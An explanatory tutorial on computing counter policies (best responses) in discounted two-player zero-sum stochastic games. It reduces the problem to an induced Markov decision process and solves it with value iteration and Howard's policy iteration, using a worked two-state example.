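# Counter policies in two-player zero-sum games: finding a best response by solving a single-agent control problem

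## Zero-sum games with states: policies, values and Q-functions

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. Many such games, including chess and Go, move through *states*, so the players' choices affect both the current payoff and the position from which they play next. A *counter policy*, usually called a *best response*, is a way of playing that does as well as any other against a particular opponent whose way of playing stays fixed. Finding one is easier than solving the whole game because only one player still has decisions to make, which turns the game into a single-agent control problem with well-understood solution methods. Researchers use counter policies to compute equilibria and to find out how much a given policy can lose to an opponent who has worked it out.

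The players here are Max, who receives the payoff and wants it large, and Min, who pays it and wants it small.

### One player, many states

The single-agent problem is a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, builds it from five parts:

- a set of states;
- a set of actions;
- transition probabilities P(s'|s,a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s';
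- rewards r(s,a);
- a discount factor γ, which here is at least 0 and less than 1.

At each step the agent sees the state s, picks an action a, collects the reward r(s,a) and moves to the next state. It aims to maximize the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward t steps from now. Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, notes that the discount factor γ can also be read as the probability that play continues after the current move. Both readings give the same expected total.

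A *policy* is a rule for picking actions, and it can depend on the whole history of play. A *stationary* policy depends only on the current state, though it may still pick actions at random. A *deterministic* policy never picks at random.

The best total that an agent can expect from each state satisfies the *Bellman equation*:

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s') ]

The sum runs over the possible next states s'. The value of a state is the reward of the best action plus the discounted expected value of the state that action leads to. The quantity in brackets is the *Q-function* of the MDP, Q(s,a).

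V appears on both sides of the equation, so we need to check that a solution exists and is unique. Neyman shows both in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games* by treating the right-hand side as a map that takes a guess at V and returns a new guess. If two guesses differ by at most d in every state, the new guesses differ by at most γd. A map that shrinks distances in this way is a *contraction*, and a contraction has exactly one fixed point, a function that it returns unchanged. An agent who picks a maximising action in every state earns exactly this V from any starting state, and no other policy earns more. Neyman credits the result to David Blackwell. The optimal policy is both stationary and deterministic, which matters later. With finitely many states and actions and a fixed discount factor, an agent in an MDP gains nothing from using memory or randomising its actions.

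### Two players, one decision

In a *matrix game*, Max picks a row a and Min picks a column b at the same time. Max gains the entry M(a,b) and Min loses the same amount. Choosing at random can be useful against an opponent. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, any fixed choice loses to an opponent who knows it.

A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over one's actions. Write M(x,y) for the expected payoff when Max uses the mix x and Min the mix y. A *saddle point* is a pair (x*, y*) from which neither player gains by deviating alone:

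M(x, y*) ≤ M(x*, y*) ≤ M(x*, y)   for all x and y

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite matrix game has a saddle point in mixed strategies. The payoff there is the *value* of the game, val(M), which is the most that Max can secure against every reply and the least to which Min can hold Max. Linear programming finds the value in general, but the running example below uses a small case that needs only algebra. Let M be a 2×2 matrix with positive numbers p and q on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If Max plays the top row with probability x, the left column gives Max px and the right column gives q(1 − x). Min will pick the smaller of these, so Max does best to make them equal by setting x = q/(p + q), and the value is pq/(p + q). Max plays the row with the bigger prize *less* often, because otherwise Min would choose the column where that row pays zero.

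### Two players, many states

A *stochastic game*, or *Markov game*, has a matrix game at every state. Rewards r(s,a,b) and transition probabilities P(s'|s,a,b) depend on both players' actions. Shapley introduced the model in *Stochastic Games* (1953), and Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call it the first general dynamic model of a game. It came slightly before Richard Bellman's work on MDPs, although textbooks now usually present the MDP first and the game as its extension. Littman notes that a stochastic game reduces to an MDP when the opponent has only one action, and to a matrix game when there is only one state.

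*A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Renault, 2019) describes the *simultaneous-move* form. Both players see the state and choose their actions at the same time. Min pays Max, and both actions become public. The next state is then drawn at random, and both players see it.

In the *turn-based* form, each state belongs to one player, and only that player's action counts. Shah, Somani and colleagues (2020) note in *On Reinforcement Learning for Turn-based Zero-sum Markov Games* that chess and Go have this form if the state includes whose turn it is. Littman observes that when turns alternate, some deterministic policy always does at least as well as the best random one, because neither player has to guess the other's current action. When players move simultaneously, they may need to randomise. Littman gives the example of a simplified soccer game on a four-by-five grid. In one position,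 the defender can block any deterministic choice by the player with the ball forever, and only a random choice between standing still and moving south guarantees an opening.

The game that accompanies the rest of the text has two states, A and C, and a discount factor of 1/2. At A both players act at once:

| At A | Min picks left | Min picks right |
|---|---|---|
| **Max picks up** | pays 3, play moves to C | pays 0, game ends |
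| **Max picks down** | pays 0, game ends | pays 4, game ends |

Only Max acts at C. *Stop* and *return* both give a reward of 1, but *stop* ends the game and *return* leads back to A. The end of the game counts as another state, where every reward is 0, so its value is 0.

### The value of a pair of policies

Let μ be a stationary policy for Max and ν one for Min. The *value function* V(s; μ, ν) is the expected discounted reward to Max when play starts in s and the players follow μ and ν. Because both policies are fixed, we can compute it just by solving a system of linear equations, one per state.

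Suppose both players toss a fair coin at A and Max always stops at C. Then V(C) = 1. At A, each of the four pairs of actions has probability ¼, and two of them yield nothing, so V(A) = ¼(3 + ½ × 1) + ¼ × 4 = 1.875.

The *joint Q-function* separates the current pair of actions from everything that follows:

Q(s,a,b) = r(s,a,b) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a,b) V(s')

Here V is the value function of the policies the players follow from the next step on. In a turn-based game, one of the two actions has no effect, so Shah and colleagues write Q(s,a) with a single action. The average of Q(s,a,b) over actions drawn from μ and ν in state s is V(s; μ, ν).

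Q gives the value of a single deviation from a policy. In the coin-tossing example, suppose Max returns once from C and then reverts to the old policy. This earns 1 + ½ × 1.875 = 1.9375, nearly twice what stopping earns, so Max should evidently return from C instead of stopping. But a better policy at C also changes the value of (up, left) at A, which may change how both players should act there, and it is not obvious that these adjustments ever converge.

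### Shapley's theorem

It does settle, at least on paper. Shapley's theorem covers every discounted zero-sum stochastic game with finitely many states and actions. Such a game has stationary *equilibrium policies* μ* and ν*, meaning that for every state s and all policies μ and ν,

V(s; μ, ν*) ≤ V(s; μ*, ν*) ≤ V(s; μ*, ν)

This is the saddle-point condition again, holding at all states at once. All equilibrium pairs have the same value function, the *game value* V*.

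*Polynomial stochastic games via sum of squares optimization* (Shah and Parrilo, 2008) adapts Shapley's proof to games with infinitely many actions. The finite version of the proof uses the *Shapley operator* T, which turns any guess V at the game value into a new guess TV. For each state s, TV(s) is the value of the matrix game with entries r(s,a,b) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a,b) V(s'). T is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation with "solve a matrix game" in place of "take the maximum".

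1. If every entry of one matrix lies within δ of the matching entry of another, the values of the two games differ by at most δ. Max can carry the best mix for one matrix over to the other and lose at most δ by doing so, and the same holds for Min.
2. If two guesses V and W differ by at most d in every state, the matrices built from them differ by at most γd in every entry, because the future enters with weight γ. By step 1, TV and TW then differ by at most γd. So T is a contraction and has exactly one fixed point, V*.
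3. At each state, let μ* be Max's optimal mix in the matrix built from V*. Suppose Max plays it for one step and then receives V* of the next state as a lump sum. Max expects at least V*(s), whatever Min does. Now replace the lump sum by another step of the same play, and so on. After k steps the lump sum still outstanding carries weight γᵏ, which shrinks to nothing, so μ* by itself earns at least V*(s) against any opponent.
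4. The same argument for Min gives a policy ν* that never pays more than V*(s) in expectation. Together μ* and ν* form an equilibrium with value V*.

Step 3 does not require Min to play a stationary policy. Sorin's *Discounted Stochastic Games* proves that the guarantee holds against any strategy Min uses, including one that depends on the entire history.

That all equilibria have the same value follows from the inequalities alone. Let (μ₁, ν₁) and (μ₂, ν₂) both be equilibria. Then, at every state,

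V(μ₁, ν₁) ≤ V(μ₁, ν₂) ≤ V(μ₂, ν₂) ≤ V(μ₂, ν₁) ≤ V(μ₁, ν₁)

The chain starts and ends with the same number, so all its terms are equal. It also follows that combining one player's policy from one equilibrium with the other player's policy from another, such as μ₁ with ν₂, gives an equilibrium. Max therefore doesn't need to know which equilibrium Min has in mind. Games that are not zero-sum generally don't have this property.

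Shapley's original games ended with some positive probability at every step instead of using a discount factor. This has the same effect, and Shah and Parrilo note that one can convert either kind of game into the other without changing the equilibrium values. Sorin, Neyman and Renault multiply all payoffs by one minus the discount factor γ, so that values become weighted averages of the rewards. With γ = 1/2, for example, a value of 2 becomes 1.

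For the running game the fixed point comes out by hand. Write v for V*(A). Max never has to pay anything, so v cannot be negative, and returning from C is at least as good as stopping. Hence V*(C) = 1 + v/2. The entry for (up, left) at A is then 3 + ½(1 + v/2) = 3.5 + v/4, the entry for (down, right) is 4, and the others are 0. The diagonal formula gives

v = 4(3.5 + v/4) / (7.5 + v/4), or v² + 26v − 56 = 0

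The roots are 2 and −28, so V*(A) = 2 and V*(C) = 1 + 1 = 2. Write Q* for the joint Q-function built from V*. At A it is

| Q* at A | left | right |
|---|---|---|
| **up** | 4 | 0 |
| **down** | 0 | 4 |

or [[4,0],[0,4]] for short. Both players mix evenly, and the value of the matrix is 2, as it must be. At C, stopping is worth 1 and returning is worth 2, so Max returns.

With the initial guess V = 0, the matrix at A is [[3,0],[0,4]], which has value 12/7, and the updated value at C is 1. This application of T reduces the largest error from 2 to 1, the smallest reduction that the contraction factor γ = 1/2 allows. Applying T repeatedly is one of several algorithms for computing the game value.

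The example was designed to have a whole-number answer, but the value of a stochastic game can be irrational even when its rewards, probabilities and discount factor are rational. An MDP with rational inputs has rational values because they solve linear equations. In a stochastic game the equations can be nonlinear, like the quadratic equation for v above. In one of Renault's examples, only one state matters, each player has two actions, and every payoff is 0 or 1, yet the value in averaged units is 1/(1 + √(1 − γ)). At γ = 1/2 that is 2 − √2, about 0.586.

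### Counter policies, guarantees and exploitability

An equilibrium is a statement about two policies at once. Split it in half and each half is about a counter policy. Given a policy μ for Max, a policy ν for Min is a *counter policy* to μ if, for every state s and every other policy ν' of Min,

V(s; μ, ν) ≤ V(s; μ, ν')

A counter policy of Max to a given ν is defined in the same way, with the inequality reversed. A pair (μ, ν) is an equilibrium exactly when each policy is a counter policy to the other.

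The name differs from paper to paper. Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick (2010), in *Strategy iteration is strongly polynomial for 2-player turn-based stochastic games*, write "optimal counter strategy". Their player 1 is the minimiser, which matters when comparing formulas. Shah and colleagues write "optimal counter policy". Most others write "best response", sometimes with a weaker meaning. For example, Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues (2025), in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, require a best response to be optimal only on average over a given distribution of starting states. Such a policy may play badly in states that are never reached from those starting states. The definition used here requires optimality from every state.

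In a finite discounted game, a player facing a fixed stationary policy always has a counter policy that is best from every state, so the player never needs one policy from A and a different one from C. Hansen and colleagues remark that the existence of such a policy is not immediately clear. It follows because the fixed policy leaves the player with an MDP, and an MDP has a policy that is optimal from every state.

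Counter policies need not be unique, and a counter policy to an equilibrium policy need not be part of an equilibrium itself. When Max plays the equilibrium policy of the running game, Min's actions left and right both give Max exactly 2 at A. Every policy of Min is then a counter policy, including "always left". But "always left" is a poor policy, because Max can respond with up at A and return at C, which keeps play cycling and gives Max 14/3 from A, more than twice the game value.

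The *guarantee* of μ, also called its security value, is what it earns against a counter policy:

minimum over ν of V(s; μ, ν)

A Max policy's guarantee is its lowest expected return over all of Min's policies. No policy guarantees Max more than V*(s), since Min can always play ν*, and μ* guarantees exactly that much. *Playing Markov Games Without Observing Payoffs* (2025) calls a policy that guarantees V*(s) a "safety level policy". A Min policy's guarantee is Max's highest expected return against it, so a lower value is better for Min.

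The *exploitability* of a policy μ of Max at state s is V*(s) minus the guarantee of μ at s. For a policy ν of Min, it is the guarantee of ν at s minus V*(s). *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) gives the same definition for matrix games. Exploitability is never negative, and it is zero at every state exactly when the policy belongs to some equilibrium.

Take three policies for Max in the running game, all of which return at C:

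| Max's policy at A | Counter action of Min | Guarantee at A | Exploitability at A |
|---|---|---|---|
| up and down equally often | either | 2 | 0 |
| up with probability 4/7 | right | 12/7 | 2/7 |
| always up | right | 0 | 2 |

The policy in the middle row is the one Max would choose by solving the matrix of immediate rewards [[3,0],[0,4]] and ignoring that (up, left) also leads to C. It guarantees 2/7 less than the game value. "Always up" guarantees 0, the worst possible guarantee in this game, yet it earns exactly 2, the full game value, against an opponent who mixes evenly at A. A match against an equilibrium player would therefore not reveal its weakness. Finding it requires computing or training the counter policy.

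Many papers report a single number for a pair of policies. *Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2020) adds the shortfalls of the two players. V* then cancels, and what remains is

[maximum over μ' of V(s; μ', ν)] − [minimum over ν' of V(s; μ, ν')]

*Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) uses "exploitability" and "Nash gap" interchangeably for a pair's distance from equilibrium. The value of the game cancels in the sum, so two counter policies are enough to compute it without knowing that value. However, the sum does not show which player is at fault. For "always up" against an evenly mixing Min, the sum is 2 at A, all of it due to Max's policy.

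## Fixing one player's policy turns the game into a Markov decision process

Suppose Max commits to a stationary policy μ. Max's moves may still be random, but in each state every move has a fixed probability that Min cannot change. Min can therefore treat Max as part of the environment, which leaves a control problem with one decision-maker. Yan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games*, treat this step as obvious and give it one sentence. The step is short but easy to get wrong in code, and the proof shows which assumptions it needs.

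### Building the induced MDP

The *induced MDP* of μ is the problem that Min faces once μ is fixed. To build it:

1. Keep the states and the discount factor of the game.
2. Make Min's actions the only actions.
3. Average the reward over Max's action: r_μ(s,b) = Σₐ μ(a|s) r(s,a,b).
4. Average the transition probabilities in the same way: P_μ(s'|s,b) = Σₐ μ(a|s) P(s'|s,a,b).
5. Look for the policy that makes the expected discounted reward as *small* as possible, since the rewards still go to Max.

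*Markov (aka stochastic) games* (Farina, 2024) gives the same two formulas for games with any number of players, with the average taken over the joint action of all the other players. To find a counter policy for Max against a fixed ν, we swap the roles by averaging over b with the weights ν(b|s) and maximising.

The weights μ(a|s) do not depend on b, because the players move at the same time and Max cannot react to Min's current choice. For each s and b, the probabilities P_μ(s'|s,b) sum to 1 because they are an average of probability distributions. The new problem has one reward for each pair (s,b) instead of one for each triple (s,a,b), so its size does not depend on how many actions Max has.

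Take the running game, and let μ play up with probability 3/4 at A and return at C. If Min picks left at A, Max receives 3 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, which averages 9/4. Play moves to C exactly when Max picked up, so with probability 3/4. If Min picks right, Max receives 4 with probability 1/4, which averages 1, and the game ends either way. At C, Max collects 1 and returns to A. The induced MDP is therefore:

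| State | Min's action | Expected reward to Max | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | left | 9/4 | C with probability 3/4, otherwise the game ends |
| A | right | 1 | the game ends |
| C | none to choose | 1 | A |

Max has disappeared from the table. Min has one real decision, at A, and any method for solving MDPs will settle it.

### States that belong to Max

A state that Max alone controls, such as C, stays in the MDP but has a single forced action. If μ is random in that state, the action has the average reward Σₐ μ(a|s) r(s,a) and transition probabilities Σₐ μ(a|s) P(s'|s,a). States that belong to Min do not change.

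In a turn-based game, only one player, Max or Min, chooses an action in each state. Fixing Max's policy μ therefore leaves Max with one action in every state, so the stochastic game reduces to an MDP in which Min makes all the decisions.

Sidford, Wang and colleagues (2019) write the same construction as a "half" Bellman operator in *Solving Discounted Stochastic Two-Player Games with Near-Optimal Time and Sample Complexity*. The operator updates an estimate of the values by using the prescribed action in the fixed player's states and the best available action in the other player's states. Like the full operator, it is a contraction, and its only fixed point is the value of the fixed policy against a counter policy. When the fixed policy is μ, this value is μ's guarantee.

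When turns strictly alternate, we can also combine each of Min's moves with Max's reply, so that only Min's states remain. Each step of the new problem then covers two steps of the game, so the discount factor becomes γ². The reward for a move becomes its original reward plus γ times the expected reward of Max's reply.

### Why an optimal policy of the MDP is a counter policy

Let σ be any policy of Min. It may choose actions at random and depend on the whole history h of states and Min's own actions. We compare using σ against μ in the game with using σ in the induced MDP.

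In the game, each step multiplies the probability of a course of play by three factors:

μ(a|s) × σ(b|h) × P(s'|s,a,b)

To get the probability of a sequence of states and Min's actions alone, sum over everything Max might have done. Max's action at a given step appears only in that step's first and third factors, because σ does not depend on it. The sum can therefore be done one step at a time, and each step becomes

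σ(b|h) × P_μ(s'|s,b)

This is the factor for the same step in the induced MDP, so σ produces every finite sequence of states and Min's actions with the same probability in both problems. The distribution over infinite sequences is therefore also the same, because a policy, a starting state and a transition rule determine a single such distribution, a result given in RL Theory's lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem*.

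In the running game, for example, suppose Min always plays left. Play goes from A to C, back to A and then to the end if Max plays up the first time and down the second, which has probability 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16. Multiplying the transition probabilities in the induced MDP's table gives the same result, with 3/4 for going from A to C, 1 for returning to A and 1/4 for going from A to the end.

The rewards do not have the same distribution in the two problems. In the game, left gives Max 3 if play moves to C and 0 otherwise. In the MDP, left always gives Max 9/4, whatever the next state. But the expected reward of a step, given the state and Min's action, is r_μ(s,b) in both. The expected discounted total is therefore also the same, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations even when the terms depend on each other.

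Every policy of Min thus has the same value in the MDP as in the game against μ, from every starting state. A policy is therefore a counter policy to μ exactly when it is optimal in the MDP from every state. The optimal value of the MDP is the guarantee of μ.

### One policy for every starting state

As we saw from the Bellman equation, an MDP has a memoryless policy that is optimal from every state, even among policies that use memory. The proof in RL Theory also explains why memory doesn't help, by counting discounted visits.

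Fix a starting state and a policy σ, which may use memory. Let d(s,b) be the sum, over all times t, of γᵗ times the probability under σ that Min is in state s and plays b at time t. The expected discounted reward is then Σ d(s,b) r_μ(s,b), so σ affects it only through d(s,b). Define a stationary policy that plays b in state s with probability d(s,b) divided by the sum of d(s,b') over all actions b'. In states that σ never reaches, it can choose any action. This policy has the same d(s,b) as σ, and so the same value. Therefore, for any policy with memory and any starting state, some stationary policy achieves the same value from that state.

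That stationary policy may depend on the starting state, however, and a counter policy has to work from all of them. Let W(s) be the lowest value that any stationary policy of Min can reach from s, and let ν play, in each state, an action that minimises

r_μ(s,b) + γ Σ P_μ(s'|s,b) W(s')

The minimum of this expression is at most W(s), because no stationary policy can do better than W from the next state on. The lump-sum argument from the proof of Shapley's theorem then shows that playing ν at every step achieves a value of at most W(s) from every state s. The policy ν is stationary, and it is deterministic if Min breaks ties in a fixed way.

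Min may know more than the states and its own past actions. *Reinforcement Learning: Theory and Algorithms* (Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) proves the theorem for policies that can also react to past rewards. The proof works because, once the next state is known, the best achievable future does not depend on the earlier state, action or reward.

In a simultaneous-move game Min also sees Max's past actions, but these are no help against a stationary μ. Given s, b and s', Min can work out how likely each of Max's actions was:

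μ(a|s) P(s'|s,a,b) / P_μ(s'|s,b)

Min could ignore Max's actual action and sample a substitute from this distribution, and the joint distribution of the states and Min's later actions would stay the same. Observing Max's actions therefore helps Min no more than private randomization, which the MDP already allows.

### Why the counter policy need not mix

In the running game, both equilibrium policies choose actions at random at A. Min still has a deterministic counter policy to every stationary μ, including the equilibrium μ.

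Min gains nothing by randomising against a fixed μ, because the value of a mix is the average of the values of its actions, and an average is never lower than its smallest term. In the game itself, Min mixes so that Max cannot exploit a predictable choice, but in the induced MDP Max cannot adapt because its policy is fixed.

In the MDP induced by the equilibrium policy μ*, Max plays up half the time at A and returns at C. Left has an expected reward of 3/2 and leads to C with probability 1/2, while right has an expected reward of 2 and ends the game. C has value 2, so the expected total for left is 3/2 + ½ × ½ × 2 = 2, the same as for right. Such a tie must occur wherever an equilibrium policy of Min mixes, because every action in the mix must be a best action against μ*. Any mix of left and right is therefore a best response to μ*, but only the equilibrium mix also prevents Max from getting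 more than the value of the game.

In *Efficient exploration of zero-sum stochastic games*, Martin and Sandholm (2020) use the fact that a best response in a matrix game can be deterministic to replace a minimum over infinitely many mixed strategies with a minimum over finitely many actions. Likewise, we can find the guarantee of μ by considering only Min's deterministic stationary policies. The running game has only two. A game with m actions in each of n states has mⁿ, which is far too many to try one by one when the game is large, but solving the MDP does not require trying them all.

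Ties also make counter policies non-unique. RL Theory points out that ties are common, since copying an action under a new name adds another optimal action in every state where the original was optimal. If several actions tie for best in a state, Min can choose any of them or any mix, regardless of its choices in other states. All these policies have the same value against μ, but they can differ greatly against other opponents, as "always left" and the even mix do in the running game.

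Some algorithms remove the ties. *Bilevel Optimization over Saddle Points of Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2026) adds an entropy term to the payoff, which rewards a policy for being random. The opponent's fixed policy goes into the rewards and transitions as before, but the resulting MDP has exactly one optimal policy. That policy is optimal for the payoff with the entropy term, but in the original game it may only be close to a counter policy.

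### What the argument assumes

The proof uses three properties of the problem, and each can fail in practice.

*Max's policy is fixed and stationary.* If Max learns during play or reacts to Min's earlier actions, μ(a|s) is no longer a single number and the averages in steps 3 and 4 do not exist. Adding information to the state sometimes fixes this. When Max remembers only a limited stretch of play, the state can include that stretch, and *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proves that some best response then depends only on this larger state. When the game lasts a set number of steps, Farina notes that the state has to include the time left, because good play usually depends on it. Ding accordingly defines the best response in such games with a separate rule for each step.

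A counter policy exists whether or not Min knows μ. Min needs to know μ to compute the policy from the formulas, and otherwise has to learn from play.

*Min observes the state.* Without this assumption, two states may look the same to Min, and any policy that depends only on what Min currently sees must choose the same action, or the same mix of actions, in both. The best choice for one may be bad for the other. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) notes that, with partial observation, there need not be a stationary policy that is best from every state, so a counter policy may not exist among policies of this kind.

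*Min's objective is the expected discounted reward.* The proof used this assumption when it replaced random rewards with their averages. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026) likewise states that randomising cannot help when the objective is a single expected discounted cost.

Suppose instead that Min also dislikes variance. The induced MDP is then the wrong model, because it treats left at A as a certain payment of 9/4 when the actual payment is 3 or 0. Keeping the rewards random would fix the model, but the theorem still would not hold. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) finds an optimal policy that is deterministic but depends on the rewards collected so far, so the current state alone is not enough to determine the action.

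### Common mistakes

An easy mistake is to average the rewards to get r_μ but copy the transitions from the original game. Martin and Sandholm average both. In the running game, the only entry at A that leads to another state is (up, left), which leads to C, so a program with this mistake might record that left always leads to C.

The faulty transitions can change the answer. Suppose Max plays up with probability 0.45 and returns at C. Right costs Min 4 × 0.55 = 2.2. If Min always plays left, the cost v satisfies v = 1.35 + ½ × 0.45 × (1 + v/2), which gives about 1.77, so left is the counter action. With the faulty transitions, the equation becomes v = 1.35 + ½(1 + v/2), and left appears to cost about 2.47. The program therefore picks right and reports that μ guarantees Max 2.2, which overstates the true guarantee of about 1.77.

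Checking that each row's probabilities add up to 1 will not catch this error, because a row that gives C probability 1 passes. The check does catch the related error of summing P(s'|s,a,b) over Max's actions without the weights μ(a|s).

Most MDP software maximises, so to find Min's best response we negate the rewards, maximise, and negate the resulting values. A program that negates the rewards and also minimises finds the Min policy that is best for Max. Against "always up" with return at C, it would choose left and report 14/3, although Min can hold Max to 0 by playing right.

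A subtler version of this error occurs when a program negates the rewards only in states where Min moves. Min has no choice at C but still loses 1 when Max receives the reward of 1 there. If the program leaves that reward's sign unchanged, it counts a visit to C as a gain for Min instead of a loss. Shah and colleagues avoid the problem by defining all values from one reference player's point of view, using Q* for that player's decisions and −Q* for the other's.

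**The state must include whose turn it is.** In some chess positions, whichever side has to move loses, so the board alone doesn't determine the value. A more basic problem is that without the turn, the induced problem is not an MDP. The next position depends on Min's action when Min is to move and on μ when Max is to move, so no single transition rule P_μ(s'|s,b) describes both cases. Treating "this board, Min to move" and "this board, Max to move" as separate states solves both problems, though this can as much as double the number of states.

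## Solving for the counter policy when the rules are known

Suppose Min knows the rewards, the transition probabilities and Max's policy μ. Finding a counter policy is then a matter of computation, and there are three standard methods: value iteration, policy iteration and linear programming. All three solve the Bellman equation of the induced MDP:

V(s) = minimum over b of [ r_μ(s,b) + γ Σ P_μ(s'|s,b) V(s') ]

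Its only solution is the guarantee of μ, written V_μ. Once Min has V_μ, any policy that picks a minimising action in every state is a counter policy.

HV is the function that the right-hand side produces from a guess V. H is the "half" Bellman operator from the previous section, a contraction with factor γ. Sidford and colleagues note that H is also *monotone*, meaning that if V is at most W in every state, then HV is at most HW in every state.

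### Value iteration

Value iteration starts from any guess and applies H repeatedly. Each application, or *sweep*, updates every state once and multiplies the largest error relative to V_μ, the fixed point of H, by at most γ.

For the policy that plays up with probability 3/4 at A, two sweeps starting from zero give the exact answer. The policy that plays up with probability 0.45 and returns at C is a more typical case. Its counter action at A is left, and its guarantee is about 1.775 at A and 1.887 at C.

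| Sweep | V(A) | V(C) | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.887 |
| 1 | 1.350 | 1.000 | 0.887 |
| 2 | 1.575 | 1.675 | 0.212 |
| 3 | 1.727 | 1.788 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 1.752 | 1.863 | 0.024 |

The error falls by more than the factor of 2 that γ = 1/2 promises, because play often ends at A.

All the estimates in the table are too low because the updates are monotone. If the first sweep lowers no entry, no later sweep does either, so the estimates rise towards V_μ from below. The first sweep lowers no entry when the estimates start at zero and no reward is negative. Three sweeps are therefore enough to show that μ guarantees Max at least 1.727 from A.

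In general we need a rule for when to stop. Hansen and colleagues stop when two successive estimates differ by less than some ε in every state. That does not mean that the error is below ε. Let U be the last estimate but one and e the largest error of HU. The largest error of U is at most ε + e, and the sweep shrinks it by γ, so e ≤ γ(ε + e), which gives

e ≤ γε / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the values may still be off by up to 0.099. By the same argument, the policy that minimises the bracket with U in place of V has a true value within γε/(1 − γ) of HU. Its true value is therefore at most 2γε/(1 − γ) higher than that of a counter policy.

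Each sweep takes little computation. It needs one sum over next states for each state-action pair, and these sums are short if most transition probabilities are zero. But many sweeps may be needed when γ is close to 1. Cutting the error by a factor of 1,000 takes at most 10 sweeps when γ = 1/2, about 690 when γ = 0.99, and about 6,900 when γ = 0.999.

The policy becomes exact even though the values usually never do. Once the errors in the values are small compared with the gap between the best action and the next best in each state, every minimising action is a correct one. In the table, left is already the minimising action at the first sweep. Min does not know the gap in advance, so Min cannot tell from value iteration alone whether the policy is right. Min can check by computing the policy's exact value and looking for a better action in any state, which is one step of the next method.

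### Howard's policy iteration

Ronald Howard's *policy iteration* (1960) works with policies instead of guesses at the value. For Min it runs as follows:

1. Start with any deterministic policy ν.
2. Compute the value V_ν of ν against μ by solving one linear equation per state.
3. In each state, find the action that minimises r_μ(s,b) + γ Σ P_μ(s'|s,b) V_ν(s'), and switch to it if it is strictly better than the current action.
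4. If no state switched, stop. Otherwise return to step 2 with the new policy.

Step 3 keeps the current action when there is a tie. Hansen and colleagues point out that without this rule, the method might switch back and forth between equally good actions and never stop.

In the induced MDP from the previous section, Max plays up with probability 3/4 at A and returns at C. Min loses 9/4 on average by playing left, which leads to C with probability 3/4, and loses 1 on average by playing right, which ends the game.

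Min starts with "always left", whose value satisfies V(A) = 9/4 + ½ × ¾ × V(C) and V(C) = 1 + ½V(A). Substituting the second equation into the first gives V(A) = 21/8 + (3/16)V(A), so V(A) = 42/13, about 3.23, and V(C) = 34/13. Right gives only 1, so Min switches to it.

The new policy, "always right", has V(A) = 1 and V(C) = 3/2. Going left once and then playing right would give 9/4 + ½ × ¾ × 3/2 = 45/16, or about 2.81. This is higher, and therefore worse, than 1, so no action changes and the method stops.

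"Always right" is therefore a counter policy. Against it, Max receives 4 when playing down, which happens a quarter of the time, and 0 when playing up. Max's policy thus guarantees an expected payoff of 1 from A, below the game value of 2, because it plays up too often.

The method works because a switch never increases the value in any state. Let ν' be the policy after step 3. Playing ν' for one step and then returning to ν gives a value of at most V_ν from every state, since ν' chooses the first action that minimizes this value. By monotonicity, playing ν' for two steps before returning gives a value no higher than playing it for one, and so on. In the limit, the value of ν' itself is at most V_ν in every state, and strictly less in each state that switched. No policy can therefore occur twice, and there are finitely many deterministic policies, so the method stops. When it does, V_ν satisfies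 the Bellman equation and equals V_μ exactly.

The first step of that argument also lets us compare Howard's method with value iteration. Playing ν' for one step and ν thereafter gives the value HV_ν, so the value of ν' lies between V_μ and HV_ν. One iteration of Howard's method therefore reduces the error at least as much as one sweep of value iteration from V_ν, and so multiplies the error by at most γ.

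### How many iterations it takes

Let n be the number of states and m the total number of Min's actions, counted separately in each state. There can be exponentially many deterministic policies, so a method that is only guaranteed to stop eventually could take a very long time. Ye (2011), in *The Simplex and Policy-Iteration Methods Are Strongly Polynomial*, proved a much stronger guarantee for a fixed discount factor. *Strongly polynomial* means that the number of arithmetic operations is bounded by a polynomial in n and m, however many digits the rewards and probabilities have. A *weakly polynomial* method may need more operations when the numbers have more digits.

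Hansen and colleagues removed a factor of n from Ye's bound for Howard's method and extended the result to the two-player algorithm that repeatedly computes counter policies. Scherrer (2013), in *Improved and Generalized Upper Bounds on the Complexity of Policy Iteration*, then removed n from the logarithm. The last column of the table gives each bound's value for 1,000 states with ten actions each and γ = 0.9.

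| Bound by | Most iterations of Howard's method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ye | (m − n) ⌈ n/(1−γ) × log(n²/(1−γ)) ⌉ | about 1.45 billion |
| Hansen and colleagues | (m + 1) ⌈ 1/(1−γ) × log(n/(1−γ)) ⌉ | about 930,000 |
| Scherrer | (m − n) ⌈ 1/(1−γ) × log(1/(1−γ)) ⌉ | 216,000 |

The sharpest of these has a short proof. For each action, define its *extra loss* as how much more Min loses by playing it once in its state and optimally afterwards than by playing optimally from the start. Suppose the current policy is not optimal, and let c be the largest extra loss among the actions it uses.

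- The policy pays at most c extra per step, so its error is at most c + γc + γ²c + …, which is c/(1 − γ).
- Any policy that uses this worst action has an error of at least c in the state where it does so.
- After k more iterations the error is at most γᵏc/(1 − γ). As soon as γᵏ is less than 1 − γ, this is below c, so the worst action has gone and can never come back.

Setting k to 1/(1−γ) × log(1/(1−γ)), rounded up, is enough. Every k iterations therefore permanently remove at least one action, and at most m − n actions can be removed, because each of the n states keeps one.

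In the running game, choosing left at A has an extra cost of 45/16 − 1 = 29/16. If we count the end of the game as a third state with a single action, Scherrer's bound is two iterations. The run above took two, one to switch the policy and one to confirm it.

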